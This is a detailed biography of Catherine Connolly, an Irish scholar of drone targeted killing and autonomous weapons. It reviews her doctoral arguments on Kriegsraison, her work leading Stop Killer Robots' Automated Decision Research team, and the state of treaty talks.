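# Catherine Connolly, researcher on autonomous weapons: a professional biography

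## Who is Catherine Connolly, and what posts has Connolly held?

Dr Catherine Connolly is an Irish scholar of international law and security. Her academic research focused on US drone strikes on suspected militants, and her later work focused on autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets based on sensor data. She completed a doctorate at Dublin City University (DCU) in 2019, taught and did research there, and in 2021 joined Stop Killer Robots, an international campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. In January 2025 the campaign listed her as manager of its research team, Automated Decision Research. By August 2026 it no longer did so, and her present post is unclear.

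### The researcher and the President

The researcher Catherine Connolly has the same name as a far better known Irish politician. The politician won a seat on Galway City Council in 1999 and entered parliament for Galway West in 2016, the politics scholar Yvonne Galligan told Falcone (2025) in *How Catherine Connolly Can Redefine Irish Politics*. She won the 2025 election and became President of Ireland on 11 November of that year, according to EveryPolitician, a database of office-holders that draws mostly on Wikidata.

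The two are easy to confuse because both have said a lot about war and arms. Holmes reported in *Connolly quizzed on EU ‘militarisation’, Syria trip and cats in TV interview* that the politician voiced concern about the European Union's "militarisation" during the presidential campaign. Her inaugural speech, quoted in Hot Press' *Life during wartime* (2025), addressed the threat of ongoing wars. Searches for the name with "weapons" or "military" will return both women.

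The employer is usually the best way to tell the two Catherine Connollys apart. The researcher is the one who speaks for DCU's School of Law and Government, Stop Killer Robots or Automated Decision Research. The title "Dr" also suggests the researcher, though journalists often omit it. The researcher studied at DCU and King's College London, while the President studied at Galway and Leeds.

The researcher's academic work can be identified more reliably by her ORCID identifier, 0000-0002-4776-525X, a permanent number that scholars attach to their publications to distinguish them from those of namesakes. DORAS, DCU's online research repository, lists her doctoral thesis and four articles under that number, all from 2017 to 2020. One of the articles, from 2019, concerns Israeli killings of Palestinians and the lack of accountability for them. A hurried reader could mistake it for a politician's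 essay, but the identifier confirms that the researcher wrote it.

### Degrees and academic posts

Connolly took a BA in International Relations at DCU and an MA in War Studies at King's College London, according to the short biography on Stop Killer Robots' staff page, *About Us* (archived January 2025). The title page of her doctoral thesis also has "B.A., M.A." after her name. Neither source gives dates for the degrees, but she worked on the doctorate for about four years, so she had probably finished both by 2014 or 2015.

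Connolly returned to DCU for a doctorate in International Law and Security Studies. The School of Law and Government paid for it with a PhD scholarship, and James Gallen, also of the school, supervised it. Her thesis, *Investigating the relationship between targeted killing, American exceptionalism and Kriegsraison* (2019), is about the legality of US drone killings and an old German doctrine that military necessity can override the laws of war.

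On 18 December 2018, Connolly signed the declaration that her thesis was her own work. The title page is dated July 2019, and DCU awarded the degree in November 2019. Examination and corrections may explain the gap between these dates. The doctorate itself dates from the award. She had published a long article from the same line of research in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law* in 2017.

After her doctorate, Connolly held a Government of Ireland Postdoctoral Fellowship from the Irish Research Council, a state funder of research in all disciplines. The campaign's biography gives no year for the award. DCU's repository lists the council as the funder of her short essay on war metaphors in the pandemic, *War and the Coronavirus pandemic* (2020), which she deposited on 17 April 2020, so the funding had begun by that spring. She is not among the postdoctoral fellows in the council's *GOI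 Awardees 2020* (2020), a list from October of that year.

That leaves an earlier round, most likely the one the Irish Research Council (2019) announced on 6 November 2019, the month DCU awarded Connolly's PhD. This is an inference, because the announcement named only a few of the winners. If it is right, Connolly was one of 79 postdoctoral researchers who shared €6,387,745, an average of about €81,000 each. The council said the awards followed rigorous peer review.

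The fellowship's length is also uncertain. These fellowships lasted one or two years, according to the University of Limerick's *IRC Postdoctoral Fellowships* (2020). A one-year award from late 2019 would have ended before Connolly left for the campaign in 2021, while a two-year award would have run into that year.

The campaign's biography and DCU's repository don't give the fellowship's subject either. The best hint is a second article the council funded, Connolly's *The domestic political roots of US perspectives on the international law* (2020), which connects American presidents' war powers with how the United States interprets the law on the use of force. That topic is close to the thesis's, so the fellowship may have extended the doctoral research. But fellows also write about other subjects, as the pandemic essay shows, and two articles are weak evidence of what the project was about.

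Connolly also lectured at DCU in international relations, international law and critical security studies, which examines whose safety a security policy serves and who gets to define the threat. The campaign's biography dates this teaching to before 2021 but gives no starting date or academic rank. Some of it may have overlapped with the doctorate or the fellowship.

### Stop Killer Robots and its subject

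In 2021 Connolly joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of non-governmental organisations that formed in October 2012 and launched publicly in 2013. Human Rights Watch coordinated the campaign until 2021, and a committee of member organisations, including Amnesty International and the Dutch peace organisation PAX, still steers it. By the end of 2025 the campaign had 301 member organisations in 76 countries, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2025).

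"Killer robot" is the campaigners' name for an autonomous weapons system, which Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* defines as one that selects targets and applies force to them based on sensor processing rather than human input. A person switches the weapon on, and its sensors then scan an area for a pattern that specialists call the target profile, such as a certain heat, shape or movement. The weapon fires when the sensor readings match that profile. Nobody approves that particular shot, and the person who activated the weapon may not know exactly when, where or whom it will strike.

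The definition depends on who makes the final decision, so it covers some fairly simple machines and excludes some very sophisticated ones. Armed forces have had some autonomous weapons for years, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges, but only certain types, for limited periods and in limited places. A remotely piloted drone falls outside the definition if a person picks the target and fires. So does an AI decision-support system, which recommends targets to people who formally make the decision. The campaign at first worked only on autonomous weapons, but in 2025 it widened its mandate to include decision-support systems.

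One reason to look beyond the strict definition is that a human decision can be a formality. The campaign's example is Project Convergence, a series of US Army trials that linked automated target selection to weapons. Drone reconnaissance and other data fed a digital map of threats, and soldiers could fire a drone's missiles from a smartphone app. Those running the trials boasted of detecting a target and firing on it within 20 seconds. Stop Killer Robots' *AI Enabled Kill Webs and the Slippery Slope towards Autonomous Weapons Systems* asks whether anybody can make a sound decision in that time. Detection takes up some of the 20 seconds, so the operator has even less time to think.

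The campaign therefore demands "meaningful human control", by which it means enough human understanding, judgement and responsibility over a use of force. A person who presses a button with no time to question the target would not meet this standard, even though a human technically made the choice. The campaign applies the standard to any use of force, including in policing and border control as well as war, and ties it to accountability, so that somebody is answerable for what the weapon does. The word "meaningful" rules out human involvement that is only a formality, but governments can't tell from the word alone how many seconds, or how much knowledge of the target, would be enough.

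Governments have argued over such questions mainly in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. One of these banned blinding lasers in 1995. On autonomous weapons, a group of government experts has been working on a draft set of elements that could become the basis of an agreement, which diplomats call the "rolling text". In September 2025 Brazil declared on behalf of 42 states, including Ireland, that they were ready to move towards negotiations on that basis. Four more states joined in November. In December 2025, 164 countries backed a resolution in the UN General Assembly, where every member state has a vote, urging the parties to the CCW to complete the elements with a view to future negotiations.

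### Manager of Automated Decision Research

Stop Killer Robots set up Automated Decision Research in 2021, the year Connolly arrived, to inform its campaign for a legally binding treaty, and launched it in 2022. The team tracks which states support a treaty, monitors weapons with autonomous features, and studies how societies respond to automated decisions outside the military. It publishes reports, briefings and newsletters.

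In January 2025 the campaign listed seven staff, three of them in Automated Decision Research: Connolly as manager, and the researchers Sai Bourothu and Gugu Dube. Dube joined in 2021, after years of work on arms control and organised crime at the Institute for Security Studies in Pretoria. Connolly's biography gives 2021 as the year she joined the campaign but no date for her appointment as manager, so it is unclear whether she ran the team from the start.

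It is also unclear when she stopped. A copy of Stop Killer Robots' *Our team* page stored in August 2026 still has a section for Automated Decision Research, which lists Bourothu and Dube but no longer Connolly. The October 2026 copy doesn't have that section, and none of the three are listed elsewhere among the staff.

Those copies show that the campaign removed Connolly from the list between January 2025 and August 2026. They date her departure less precisely, because organisations don't always update such lists promptly. For instance, the January 2025 copy omits Nicole van Rooijen, the executive director, who joined that month. Connolly could have left some time before the campaign removed her biography. She could also have kept working with the campaign in an unlisted role, although there is no positive evidence that she did.

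Mines Action Canada, a member organisation, had handled the campaign's money and personnel, but in August 2025 the campaign began operating as an independent association with a secretariat in Geneva. Connolly disappeared from the staff list in the same period. The campaign's annual report for 2025 does not mention her, and the timing alone is not evidence that the reorganisation was the reason.

Connolly's latest documented post is manager of Automated Decision Research, as of January 2025. No announcement of a departure has been found, nor any later post. The DCU repository's entry for the pandemic essay was edited on 16 October 2026, but this does not establish that Connolly returned to the university, because library staff can also edit entries and the entry does not identify who made the change.

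## What did Connolly argue about US targeted killing?

The US programme of targeted killing, the planned killing of selected people who are not in custody, began in 2002. By the time Connolly finished her doctoral thesis, drone strikes had killed an estimated 11,880 people in Afghanistan, Yemen, Pakistan and Somalia. Successive US governments called the programme lawful. Connolly (2017) argued in *'Necessity knows no law'* that the programme had brought back Kriegsraison, the old German doctrine of military necessity. Her thesis develops that argument, with one important change.

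### Kriegsraison and military necessity

Kriegsraison means "reason of war". The German professor Carl Lueder wrote the main statement of the doctrine in 1886. He held that a state could disregard the laws of war either in retaliation for an enemy's breach or in extreme necessity, when obeying them would defeat the object of the war. The state itself decided whether the circumstances justified this. In 1914 Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg defended the invasion of Belgium by telling the Reichstag that "necessity knows no law", the phrase Connolly later took for her title.

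Modern law also has a principle of military necessity, which is easy to confuse with Kriegsraison. It lets an army use the force it needs to weaken the enemy's forces, unless another rule forbids it. If a retreating unit could escape only by killing its prisoners, Kriegsraison would allow the commander to kill them, but military necessity would not, because the law forbids killing prisoners however useful it would be. After the Second World War, American judges at Nuremberg told a group of German generals that an army must follow the rules even if it loses "a battle or even a war" as a result.

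Connolly doesn't think military necessity was ever clearly separate from Kriegsraison, the doctrine that necessity can override the laws of war. The Lieber Code, which Abraham Lincoln issued to the Union army in 1863, limited military necessity to lawful measures, but it also put saving the country above "all other considerations". In 1996 the International Court of Justice could not decide whether a state might lawfully use nuclear weapons when its survival was at stake. Connolly thinks that opinion may leave room for Kriegsraison, though only in the most extreme circumstances.

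### Self-defence and imminence

Connolly argues that self-defence gave the United States a legal opening for targeted killing. The UN Charter forbids states to use force against each other, but Article 51 preserves a right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Lawyers disagree about how long a state must wait before defending itself. The classic test comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, an American steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. The US Secretary of State demanded that Britain show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming" and left no time to deliberate.

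Connolly distinguishes anticipatory self-defence, against an attack that is about to happen, from preventive self-defence, against a threat that might develop later. She finds almost no support among states for preventive self-defence. The thesis is inconsistent about anticipatory self-defence, because Connolly calls the right widely accepted and then agrees with the legal scholar Tom Ruys that it would go too far to say so.

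The George W. Bush administration openly claimed a right of preventive self-defence in 2002. Officials under Barack Obama dropped the language but, in Connolly's view, kept the policy by changing what "imminent" meant. Her main evidence is a Justice Department white paper, leaked in 2013, on when the government could kill a US citizen who was a senior al-Qaeda leader. The department's lawyers set three conditions: a high-level official had to find that the person posed an imminent threat, capture had to be infeasible, and the operation had to follow the laws of war. They wrote that an imminent threat did not require "clear evidence that a specific attack" would take place soon. The lawyers reasoned that al-Qaeda members were continually plotting and that the government might not know of every plot, so it could never be confident that no attack was about to occur.

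On that reasoning, the government could strike even if it knew of no plot. Connolly concludes that it could target a citizen almost anywhere at almost any time. That conclusion is too broad, because the paper covered only senior operational leaders whom US forces could not capture. For those people, though, the imminence condition no longer ruled out much.

*The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* (2016) supports part of this criticism. It accepts self-defence against an imminent attack but rejects force aimed at removing a long-term threat, because that would "permit perpetual warfare". But it also holds that a state's consent to strikes on its own territory removes the need to plead self-defence. Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia all consented at some point, though Pakistan later withdrew its consent, and the weak authority of the other two governments put theirs in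 doubt. Where consent was valid, the stretching of "imminent" mattered much less.

### A pattern of reasoning

In the 2017 article, Connolly compared US conduct with Germany's in the First World War. She accused US officials of reading self-defence too broadly, choosing which rules of wartime conduct to recognise, and designating places as "outside the area of active hostilities", a category that does not exist in international law.

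No US government has said that necessity overrides the law, so Connolly's thesis describes Kriegsraison as more a "modality", a pattern of argument in legal language, than a doctrine. In her account, officials declare that the nation's security is at stake and call their response self-defence. They then treat self-defence as if it also determined whom they may kill and how. When civilians die, officials call the deaths accidents.

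In 2010 Harold Koh, then the State Department's legal adviser, said that a state in an armed conflict "or in legitimate self-defence" need not give its targets legal process before using lethal force. But self-defence determines only whether a state may use force on another's territory. Whether it may kill a particular person there depends on international humanitarian law or human rights law, and a breach of those rules remains a breach even when the state is defending itself. Connolly and *The International Law Framework Regulating the Use of Armed Drones* both make this argument, relying on the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts.

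Connolly gives a Marxist explanation of why the United States gets away with targeted killing. She argues that international law still has an imperial character and that powerful states can bend it to their interests. A reader could accept the legal criticism that the white paper made "imminent" meaningless and still think that international law mostly restrains powerful states.

### Personality strikes and signature strikes

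In a personality strike, US forces try to kill a known person whom officials have put on a list. In a signature strike, they don't know the targets' names and attack them because their behaviour fits a pattern that analysts associate with militants. Connolly reports that most of the drone strikes were signature strikes. The patterns are secret, but reported examples include men travelling in a convoy with weapons. These patterns resemble the target profiles of autonomous weapons, but in a signature strike a person still decides to fire.

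In February 2002 a CIA drone killed three men near Khost in Afghanistan. The agency apparently thought the tallest was Osama bin Laden, partly because the other two seemed to treat him with reverence. According to local reports, they were civilians gathering scrap metal.

Connolly doesn't claim that signature strikes are always illegal. Soldiers in battle rarely know the names of the people they shoot at. The law requires attackers to distinguish fighters from civilians, who lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. In guidance from 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross set three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to cause military harm, or death, injury or destruction. It must cause that harm directly, or form an integral part of an operation that does. The person must also intend it to help one side against another. Members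 of an armed group are lawful targets for longer, but only if their continuous role is to fight, or to prepare or command attacks.

One signature in the thesis is the transport of weapons. A drone crew watching an unknown man drive a truck full of rifles could see the same thing on screen whether he is taking them to fighters for an ambush that evening or restocking a depot. If he is supplying the ambush, his journey is part of the attack and he is a lawful target. If he is restocking the depot, he is only adding to the group's general capacity to fight, and under the Red Cross guidance he keeps his protection from attack unless he also has a continuous combat role. The guidance is not binding, however, and the Pentagon's looser test extends to civilians who "effectively and substantially contribute" to the enemy's ability to sustain combat, so the depot run might be enough for a US commander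 to treat him as a target.

Connolly works from a catalogue of at least 14 signatures by the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller. Heller considered weapons transport always sufficient for a lawful strike, because the weapons and the truck are themselves military targets. Connolly objects that the transport has to be part of a specific operation. She conflates whether the driver may be targeted with whether the weapons may be. Her objection shows that the driver is not always a lawful target, but an army may still attack the weapons if the expected harm to civilians, including the driver, is not excessive compared with the military gain.

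This assumes that the crew has correctly identified a shipment of weapons. Heller said that a similar signature, armed men travelling in trucks, is never sufficient, and Connolly points out how common guns are in Yemen.

Connolly is less careful with a newspaper report that officials counted all men of military age in a strike zone as combatants unless intelligence "posthumously" proved them innocent. She presents this as how signature strikes work in practice. However, intelligence could rebut the presumption only after a man was dead, so it sounds more like a method of counting the dead. The report is a good reason to distrust official figures for civilian deaths, but it doesn't by itself show that crews could fire at any man they saw.

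### Are drones precise and humane?

Leon Panetta, a former US defence secretary, called drones "probably the most precise weapons in the history of warfare". Connolly replies that "precise" has a narrow technical meaning. Engineers measure a weapon's accuracy by its circular error probable, the distance from the aim point within which half the shots land. The US Air Force Weapons School calls a weapon precise if that distance is three metres.

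Connolly emphasises the half of shots that land more than three metres from the aim point, but most of those probably don't miss by far. If shots scatter evenly around the aim point in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the share landing within r metres is 1 − 2^(−(r/3)²), which is about 94% at six metres. The explosion is a bigger problem. The blast of a Hellfire missile, the drones' main weapon, can reach 15 to 20 metres, and according to US military tables, somebody 40 to 50 metres away has a 10% risk of incapacitation.

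Connolly is more convincing about the choice of target. A missile can land exactly where the crew aimed it and still kill the wrong person. The charity Reprieve found that attempts to kill 41 named people killed 1,147, about 28 for each person named. According to documents obtained by *The Intercept*, 90% of the people killed in one five-month period were not the intended targets, although Connolly accepts that some may have been militants.

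She is equally sceptical of the claim that drones are humane. They do protect their pilots, who may be in Nevada. The political scientist Daniel Byman argues that they also protect civilians, because their warheads are much smaller than a 500-pound bomb from an F-16. Connolly answers that a Reaper drone usually carries two 500-pound bombs as well as four Hellfires. She also cites the US military adviser Larry Lewis, who found that drone strikes in Afghanistan caused ten times more civilian casualties than strikes by crewed aircraft between mid-2010 and mid-2011. Drones also frighten people even when they don't fire. In a part of Yemen where drones often flew, 74% of children told the Alkarama Foundation that they felt afraid when they heard buzzing like a drone's.

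Some of the other evidence in the chapter is not about drones, such as the 2015 attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in which a crewed US gunship killed at least 22 people. The attack illustrates Connolly's point that an accurate weapon can still hit the wrong building, but it doesn't show whether drones are worse than the alternatives.

In the introduction to her thesis, Connolly predicted that governments would make the same claims for autonomous weapons. She urged people to examine those claims "while drones remain under meaningful human control".

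### The case for the programme

The US government defended the strikes both as self-defence and as acts of war. Three days after the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised force against those responsible. Officials argued that the country was in an armed conflict with al-Qaeda and its associates, wherever they were. In an armed conflict, a state may kill enemy fighters without first trying to arrest them. The Obama administration said that its strikes were necessary and proportionate, and that it distinguished fighters from civilians.

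Several scholars whom Connolly discusses go further and deny that the programme is unusual. Kenneth Anderson argues that armies have always identified hostile forces by their behaviour. Jens David Ohlin and Michael Schmitt object to giving members of armed groups more protection than soldiers. Ohlin notes that a US Army cook is a lawful target at any moment and asks why an al-Qaeda cook should be different. He also denies that such a conflict has geographical limits. Philip Mudd argues on practical grounds that signature strikes removed al-Qaeda's lower ranks faster than it could replace them.

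Connolly's main argument is that most targeted killings took place outside any armed conflict, because the violence was not intense enough and the groups were too loosely connected to count as one organised enemy. Human rights law therefore applies to those killings, and it protects life more strongly than the law of war does. The US government denies that the main treaty, the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, binds it abroad. Koh, who had defended the strikes in public, concluded in a 2010 internal memo that this was not the best reading of the treaty.

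Connolly responds to the example of the cook by arguing that members of armed groups can become civilians again, and that a loose definition of membership would expose large parts of a population to attack. Those are good reasons to demand strong evidence of membership, but they don't answer Schmitt's objection on why a cook who is certainly a member, and has not left, should be safer than a cook in an army.

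Connolly also doubts that the strikes worked. She cites a 2017 study by Max Abrahms and Jochen Mierau, who found that killing leaders had little effect on the number of attacks but led groups to target more civilians. In the thesis's abstract, Connolly says the programme's effectiveness in disrupting terrorism "appears minimal". Abrahms and Mierau's finding about leaders doesn't refute Mudd's claim, however, which was about the lower ranks.

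### Does "Kriegsraison" fit?

Kriegsraison is an odd term for the conduct of a state that says it is obeying the law. Lueder argued that necessity could override the rules, whereas US officials argued that the rules, properly read, allowed the strikes. Critics could at least challenge the officials' reading of the law, as Connolly does for much of the thesis.

The label also fits some parts of her case better than others. Kriegsraison excused breaches of the rules on how to fight, whereas the dispute over imminence is about when a state may use force at all. That dispute has a closer precedent in the old right of "self-preservation", which Connolly also discusses. Her best evidence of Kriegsraison in the narrower sense is the 2015 edition of the Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*. The legal scholars Oona Hathaway and Marty Lederman criticised it for suggesting that civilians near a military target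 had accepted the risk, so commanders could ignore their likely deaths when judging proportionality, which would leave little of the limit on civilian deaths.

The comparison is strongest on who decides. The Nuremberg judges criticised the German generals for treating military necessity as "a matter to be determined by them". US officials decided in secret who posed an imminent threat and which behaviour identified an unknown person as a militant, and outsiders had no reliable way to check. Connolly calls Kriegsraison "self-judging", and in this respect the programme was too. The charge would be much weaker if the government published the behaviours it used and let an independent body review the evidence. It is harder to establish from American lawyers' public arguments whether they were knowingly presenting necessity as law or sincerely held a very permissive view of the law.

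### The shorter publications

Connolly's 2020 article on presidents' war powers, in *Irish Studies in International Affairs*, discusses similar topics to the fifth chapter of the thesis. In that chapter, Connolly argued that Congress had given up much of its power over war, and that courts rarely interfere when presidents interpret the international law on force. A president who wants to use force therefore also has the most say over whether the United States considers it legal.

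Connolly stated the conclusion of her 2019 article in the *Cork Online Law Review* in its title, which refers to Israel's "consistent violation of the right to life of Palestinians". The subject is close to that of the thesis. The term "targeted killing" became common after Israel disclosed such a policy in 2000, and US officials criticised the Israeli killings before their own government adopted the practice.

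Connolly's essay on war metaphors in the pandemic appeared in the *Third World Approaches to International Law Review*, the journal of a school of scholars who study colonialism's influence on international law. She also draws on that school in the last chapter of her thesis.

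## What did Automated Decision Research produce under Connolly?

Connolly published her academic papers under her own name, but at Automated Decision Research she worked in a team that published mostly under the team's name. Besides monitoring governments and weapons, the team published several papers, including two on digital dehumanisation. Its 2022 study of civil and military AI and its 2023 paper on human control are credited to the team, so neither can be attributed to her personally, although she may well have contributed to both. An article she signed in 2024 is a better guide to her own views.

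### Tracking governments

The state positions monitor has a page for each country showing whether its government supports a "legally binding instrument" on autonomous weapons, meaning a treaty or protocol that states must obey once they join. In April 2025 the monitor listed 129 countries in favour, 12 against and 54 undecided, according to *The Political Landscape* (2025), a guide to national positions.

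Governments set out their views in speeches, joint declarations and written submissions, many of them long and hedged, so a label such as "in favour" leaves out much of what they said. When Stop Killer Robots (2024) summarised governments' submissions to the UN Secretary-General, it warned that its summaries did not capture "the full breadth and nuance" of each position and might contain translation errors. It advised readers in doubt to check the monitor's country pages.

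An entry in favour shows that a government supports a treaty in principle, but not what it wants the treaty to ban or whether it would negotiate without the major military powers. Supporting a treaty is also different from voting for a UN resolution. On 29 October 2026, 163 states backed a resolution on autonomous weapons in a General Assembly committee, according to Stop Killer Robots' *Latest news*. That is 34 more than the monitor's count of treaty supporters eighteen months earlier. Some governments may have changed their minds in between, but voting for a resolution also commits a government to much less than a treaty would.

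### Tracking weapons

The team's other record covers existing and announced weapons whose features are relevant to the debate on autonomy. An early example is *Increasing autonomy in weapons systems* (Kayser, 2021), a preliminary output of the project, produced with PAX, a campaign member. Its named author is Daan Kayser, not Connolly. The study describes ten systems, listing details such as the developer, country, intended use, range and payload, and explaining what each system can do without a person. Kayser took the information from company websites and military-oriented media, and did not claim that all ten were autonomous weapons.

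One entry is for the Mini Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, a small aircraft that circles until it finds a target and then destroys itself in the attack. It detects radiation from objects such as radars, stays in the air for up to two hours and carries an 8 kg warhead. The manufacturer said an operator watches a video feed and can stop the attack until the last moment, but it also advertised a "fully autonomous" option. Kayser could not establish what that involved, but thought it most likely meant that the weapon attacks without human approval. If so, the Mini Harpy is an autonomous weapons system only in that mode.

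The entry for the Blowfish, a Chinese helicopter drone, is similarly ambiguous. It includes both promotional language about drones that "engage the target autonomously" and a note that a human operator approves the attack. By contrast, the chief executive of the company behind the Australian Drone 40 said the drone would never attack a target without human confirmation. Kayser noted that some companies use autonomy as a selling point while others emphasise human decisions, perhaps with the political debate in mind. An entry based on such sources is decent evidence that a company offers a capability, but poor evidence of how well it works and no evidence that an army has used it.

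The record is probably more useful for trends than for any single weapon. Kayser expected weapons to keep changing in steps, without a "watershed moment". They would search larger areas for longer, recognise more kinds of target, operate in larger groups and do more tasks without a person.

### Do civil worries about AI validate the military ones?

In September 2022 the team compared what governments said about domestic uses of AI with what they said about AI in weapons, in Stop Killer Robots' *Artificial intelligence and automated decisions*. The researchers identified forty states that had published policies on domestic AI. They read national strategies, EU documents and international guidelines, then examined states' submissions and speeches on autonomous weapons at the UN, including recordings of the sessions.

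They grouped the concerns under four themes. The first was the general range of risks. In 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN human rights chief, had called for a moratorium on the sale and use of high-risk AI until safeguards were in place. On bias, Ireland's strategy warned of skewed training data and design, and Gerard Quinn, a UN expert on disability, doubted that an AI-directed weapon could judge whether someone's assistive device was a threat.

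On explainability, the team observed that explanations in civil policy are mainly for the person affected, whereas governments in the weapons talks mostly discussed what the user needs to know. Under the Dutch strategy, for instance, people profiled by a computer were meant to learn the logic behind the decision. In the weapons talks, France and Germany wanted commanders and operators to be able to predict a weapon's behaviour and explain it afterwards, which does nothing directly for the people the weapon is aimed at.

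The last theme, accountability, showed a similar gap. EU data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to some purely automated decisions, along with rights to complain and seek compensation. On the military side, the team discussed armed drones, the subject of Connolly's thesis, and quoted the former UN investigator Agnès Callamard on the secrecy surrounding even inquiries into civilian deaths.

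The team inferred from all this that civil concerns are "validation for parallel and related concerns in the military space". This is partly right, because software trained on unrepresentative data can misclassify people whether it is sorting job applications or heat signatures. A government that has accepted this in domestic policy can't easily deny it during the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons.

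But most of the evidence consists of governments acknowledging risks, which is easy to do. Norway wrote in its strategy that AI "can create challenges and raise many complex questions", which doesn't commit it to anything. Documented harm would be more persuasive, and Stop Killer Robots later cited some in its *Statement to the Permanent Council of the Organization of American States*. An algorithm in the Netherlands had wrongly flagged families for child welfare fraud, and police in the United States and elsewhere had arrested people after facial recognition misidentified them.

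The comparison also fits some weapons better than others. Concerns about bias and dignity apply to systems that classify people. A Mini Harpy searching for a radar doesn't classify people, although it could still behave unpredictably or kill somebody nearby.

Civilian remedies may not work for military systems, even where the concerns are the same. Civil regulators often allow automated decisions as long as people can get an explanation and challenge the result, but a challenge cannot undo a missile strike. The team concluded that the military risks are "particularly acute", which is a good reason to prevent mistakes in advance. A government could agree but reply that international humanitarian law already does this. The EU's AI Act, which was in draft when the team wrote, excludes purely military systems, partly because defence is mainly a matter for member states. The study therefore supports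 taking the military risks seriously, but the case for a new treaty also needs an argument that existing law is inadequate.

The researchers called the study an "initial sketch" and acknowledged that it represented rich countries better than poor ones. This matters for their argument because the governments of those most at risk were the least likely to have published an AI strategy. Palestine had told the weapons talks that people in the Global South would "bear the brunt" of new weapons.

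### What states agree on about human control

Governments disagree about whether human control over weapons should be "meaningful", "sufficient" or "appropriate". In Stop Killer Robots' *Convergences in state positions on human control* (2023), the team argued that governments agree on much despite these different adjectives. The paper focused on three areas that could give rules on human control a technical basis. The campaign's summary doesn't name them, but they probably resemble the requirements that Connolly (2024) set out in *Advocating for A Legally Binding Instrument on Autonomous Weapons Systems*, for the journal *Ethik und Militär*. She argued that a weapon should be predictable and understandable, and that there should be limits on how long, where and on what scale it operates.

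In Connolly's account, these requirements depend on each other. Users can predict an attack's effects only if they understand both the weapon and the place where they are using it. The longer and further the weapon flies, the more that place can change after launch.

The Mini Harpy shows why, because its 100 km range lets it reach, in principle, any point in an area of about 31,000 square kilometres, roughly the size of Belgium. No operator could know what is next to every radar in that area. If the software confined it to a few square kilometres around a known air-defence site for ten minutes, the operator could check for nearby houses first and be fairly confident that nothing important would change. Connolly gives no figures for such limits. She notes that the right measures vary with context, and that stricter limits of one kind can compensate for weaker ones of another.

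The 2022 study had already found signs of this agreement. Britain wanted military personnel to have an "appropriate" understanding of autonomous systems, and France and Germany wanted them to have a "sufficient" one. China thought states should commit not to develop or use autonomous weapons whose effects people couldn't sufficiently understand, predict or explain. But much of the disagreement may remain over what "sufficient" means. One government could take it to mean months of testing in realistic conditions, while another could take it to mean a short training course.

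### Connolly's own case for a treaty

Connolly's 2024 article supports a "two-tier" treaty, which is also the campaign's position. The treaty would ban autonomous weapons that people can't use with meaningful human control, and all autonomous weapons that target people, even those under meaningful human control. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal, subject to rules.

Connolly wrote that there were "no verified reports" of weapons that used sensors to both choose and attack targets without human approval. But she saw a trend in that direction, and mentioned loitering munitions with image recognition in Ukraine and Israel's AI target recommendation systems in Gaza.

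The campaign had been less cautious in a statement, with no named speaker, to the Organization of American States. It said that autonomous weapons were "not hypothetical" and listed three "systems of concern" already in use. One was the Turkish Kargu-2. UN experts reported in 2021 that it had been used in Libya and programmed to attack without a data link to its operator. This did not prove that the weapon had attacked on its own, so Connolly's wording was safer at the time. By August 2026, the campaign was writing of autonomous weapons "reaching the battlefield" in a briefing (Stop Killer Robots, 2026).

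### The Gospel and Lavender

Of the systems used in Gaza, the campaign was most concerned about the Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) and Lavender, both AI decision-support systems. It issued a statement on each, making clear that the software was not an autonomous weapon. Neither statement has a named author, so the views are the campaign's and not necessarily Connolly's in every detail.

The Israeli military said its Gospel system used AI to extract up-to-date intelligence and recommend targets quickly. Stop Killer Robots warned in *Use of automated targeting system in Gaza* that operators might act on the recommendations without understanding the reasons for them. Psychologists call this tendency to defer to machines "automation bias".

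Stop Killer Robots' *Use of Lavender data processing system in Gaza* relied on reporting by *+972 Magazine*. Its sources said the system scored people on "features" such as their communication patterns, social media connections and frequent changes of address, and that somebody with several incriminating features received a high rating and became a potential target. The signature strikes in Connolly's thesis were similar because they also relied on behaviour instead of proof that somebody was a militant.

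The campaign put Lavender's error margin at 10%, which may mean that one in ten people on its lists did not belong there. Only human checks could remove them, but officers reportedly had sweeping approval to adopt the lists without examining the raw intelligence. The campaign considered this a loss of meaningful human control, even though a person still made the decision.

*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from the London defence think tank RUSI, judged that Israel had used AI more for speed than for accuracy. It cautioned that nobody could fully assess the reports of this use unless the military opened its systems to inspection.

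Both campaign statements end by calling for new law on autonomous weapons, which is the weak step in their argument. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, pointed out that the description of autonomous weapons in the Geneva draft would not cover decision-support systems like those reported in Gaza. A treaty based on that description would therefore not cover Lavender. Connolly's article has the same gap, since she cited the Gaza systems as a reason for urgency but proposed rules only for autonomous weapons.

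### Where the treaty talks stand

Connolly began her article with a joint appeal from October 2023, in which the heads of the UN and the Red Cross committee urged governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. She expected little from the Geneva talks under the CCW, the UN weapons treaty. Its members decide by consensus, so in practice one state can block the rest. She called the expert group's latest mandate "weak and without ambition" because it directed diplomats to formulate elements of an instrument without deciding whether the result would be binding. She urged states to pursue "all available approaches" and saw growing interest in moving the discussion to a more inclusive forum.

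The CCW's Review Conference in November 2026 largely confirmed her pessimism. In October the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed fifteen days of negotiations in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028 (Løvold 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). Halfway through the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate one (Ziegler 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*).

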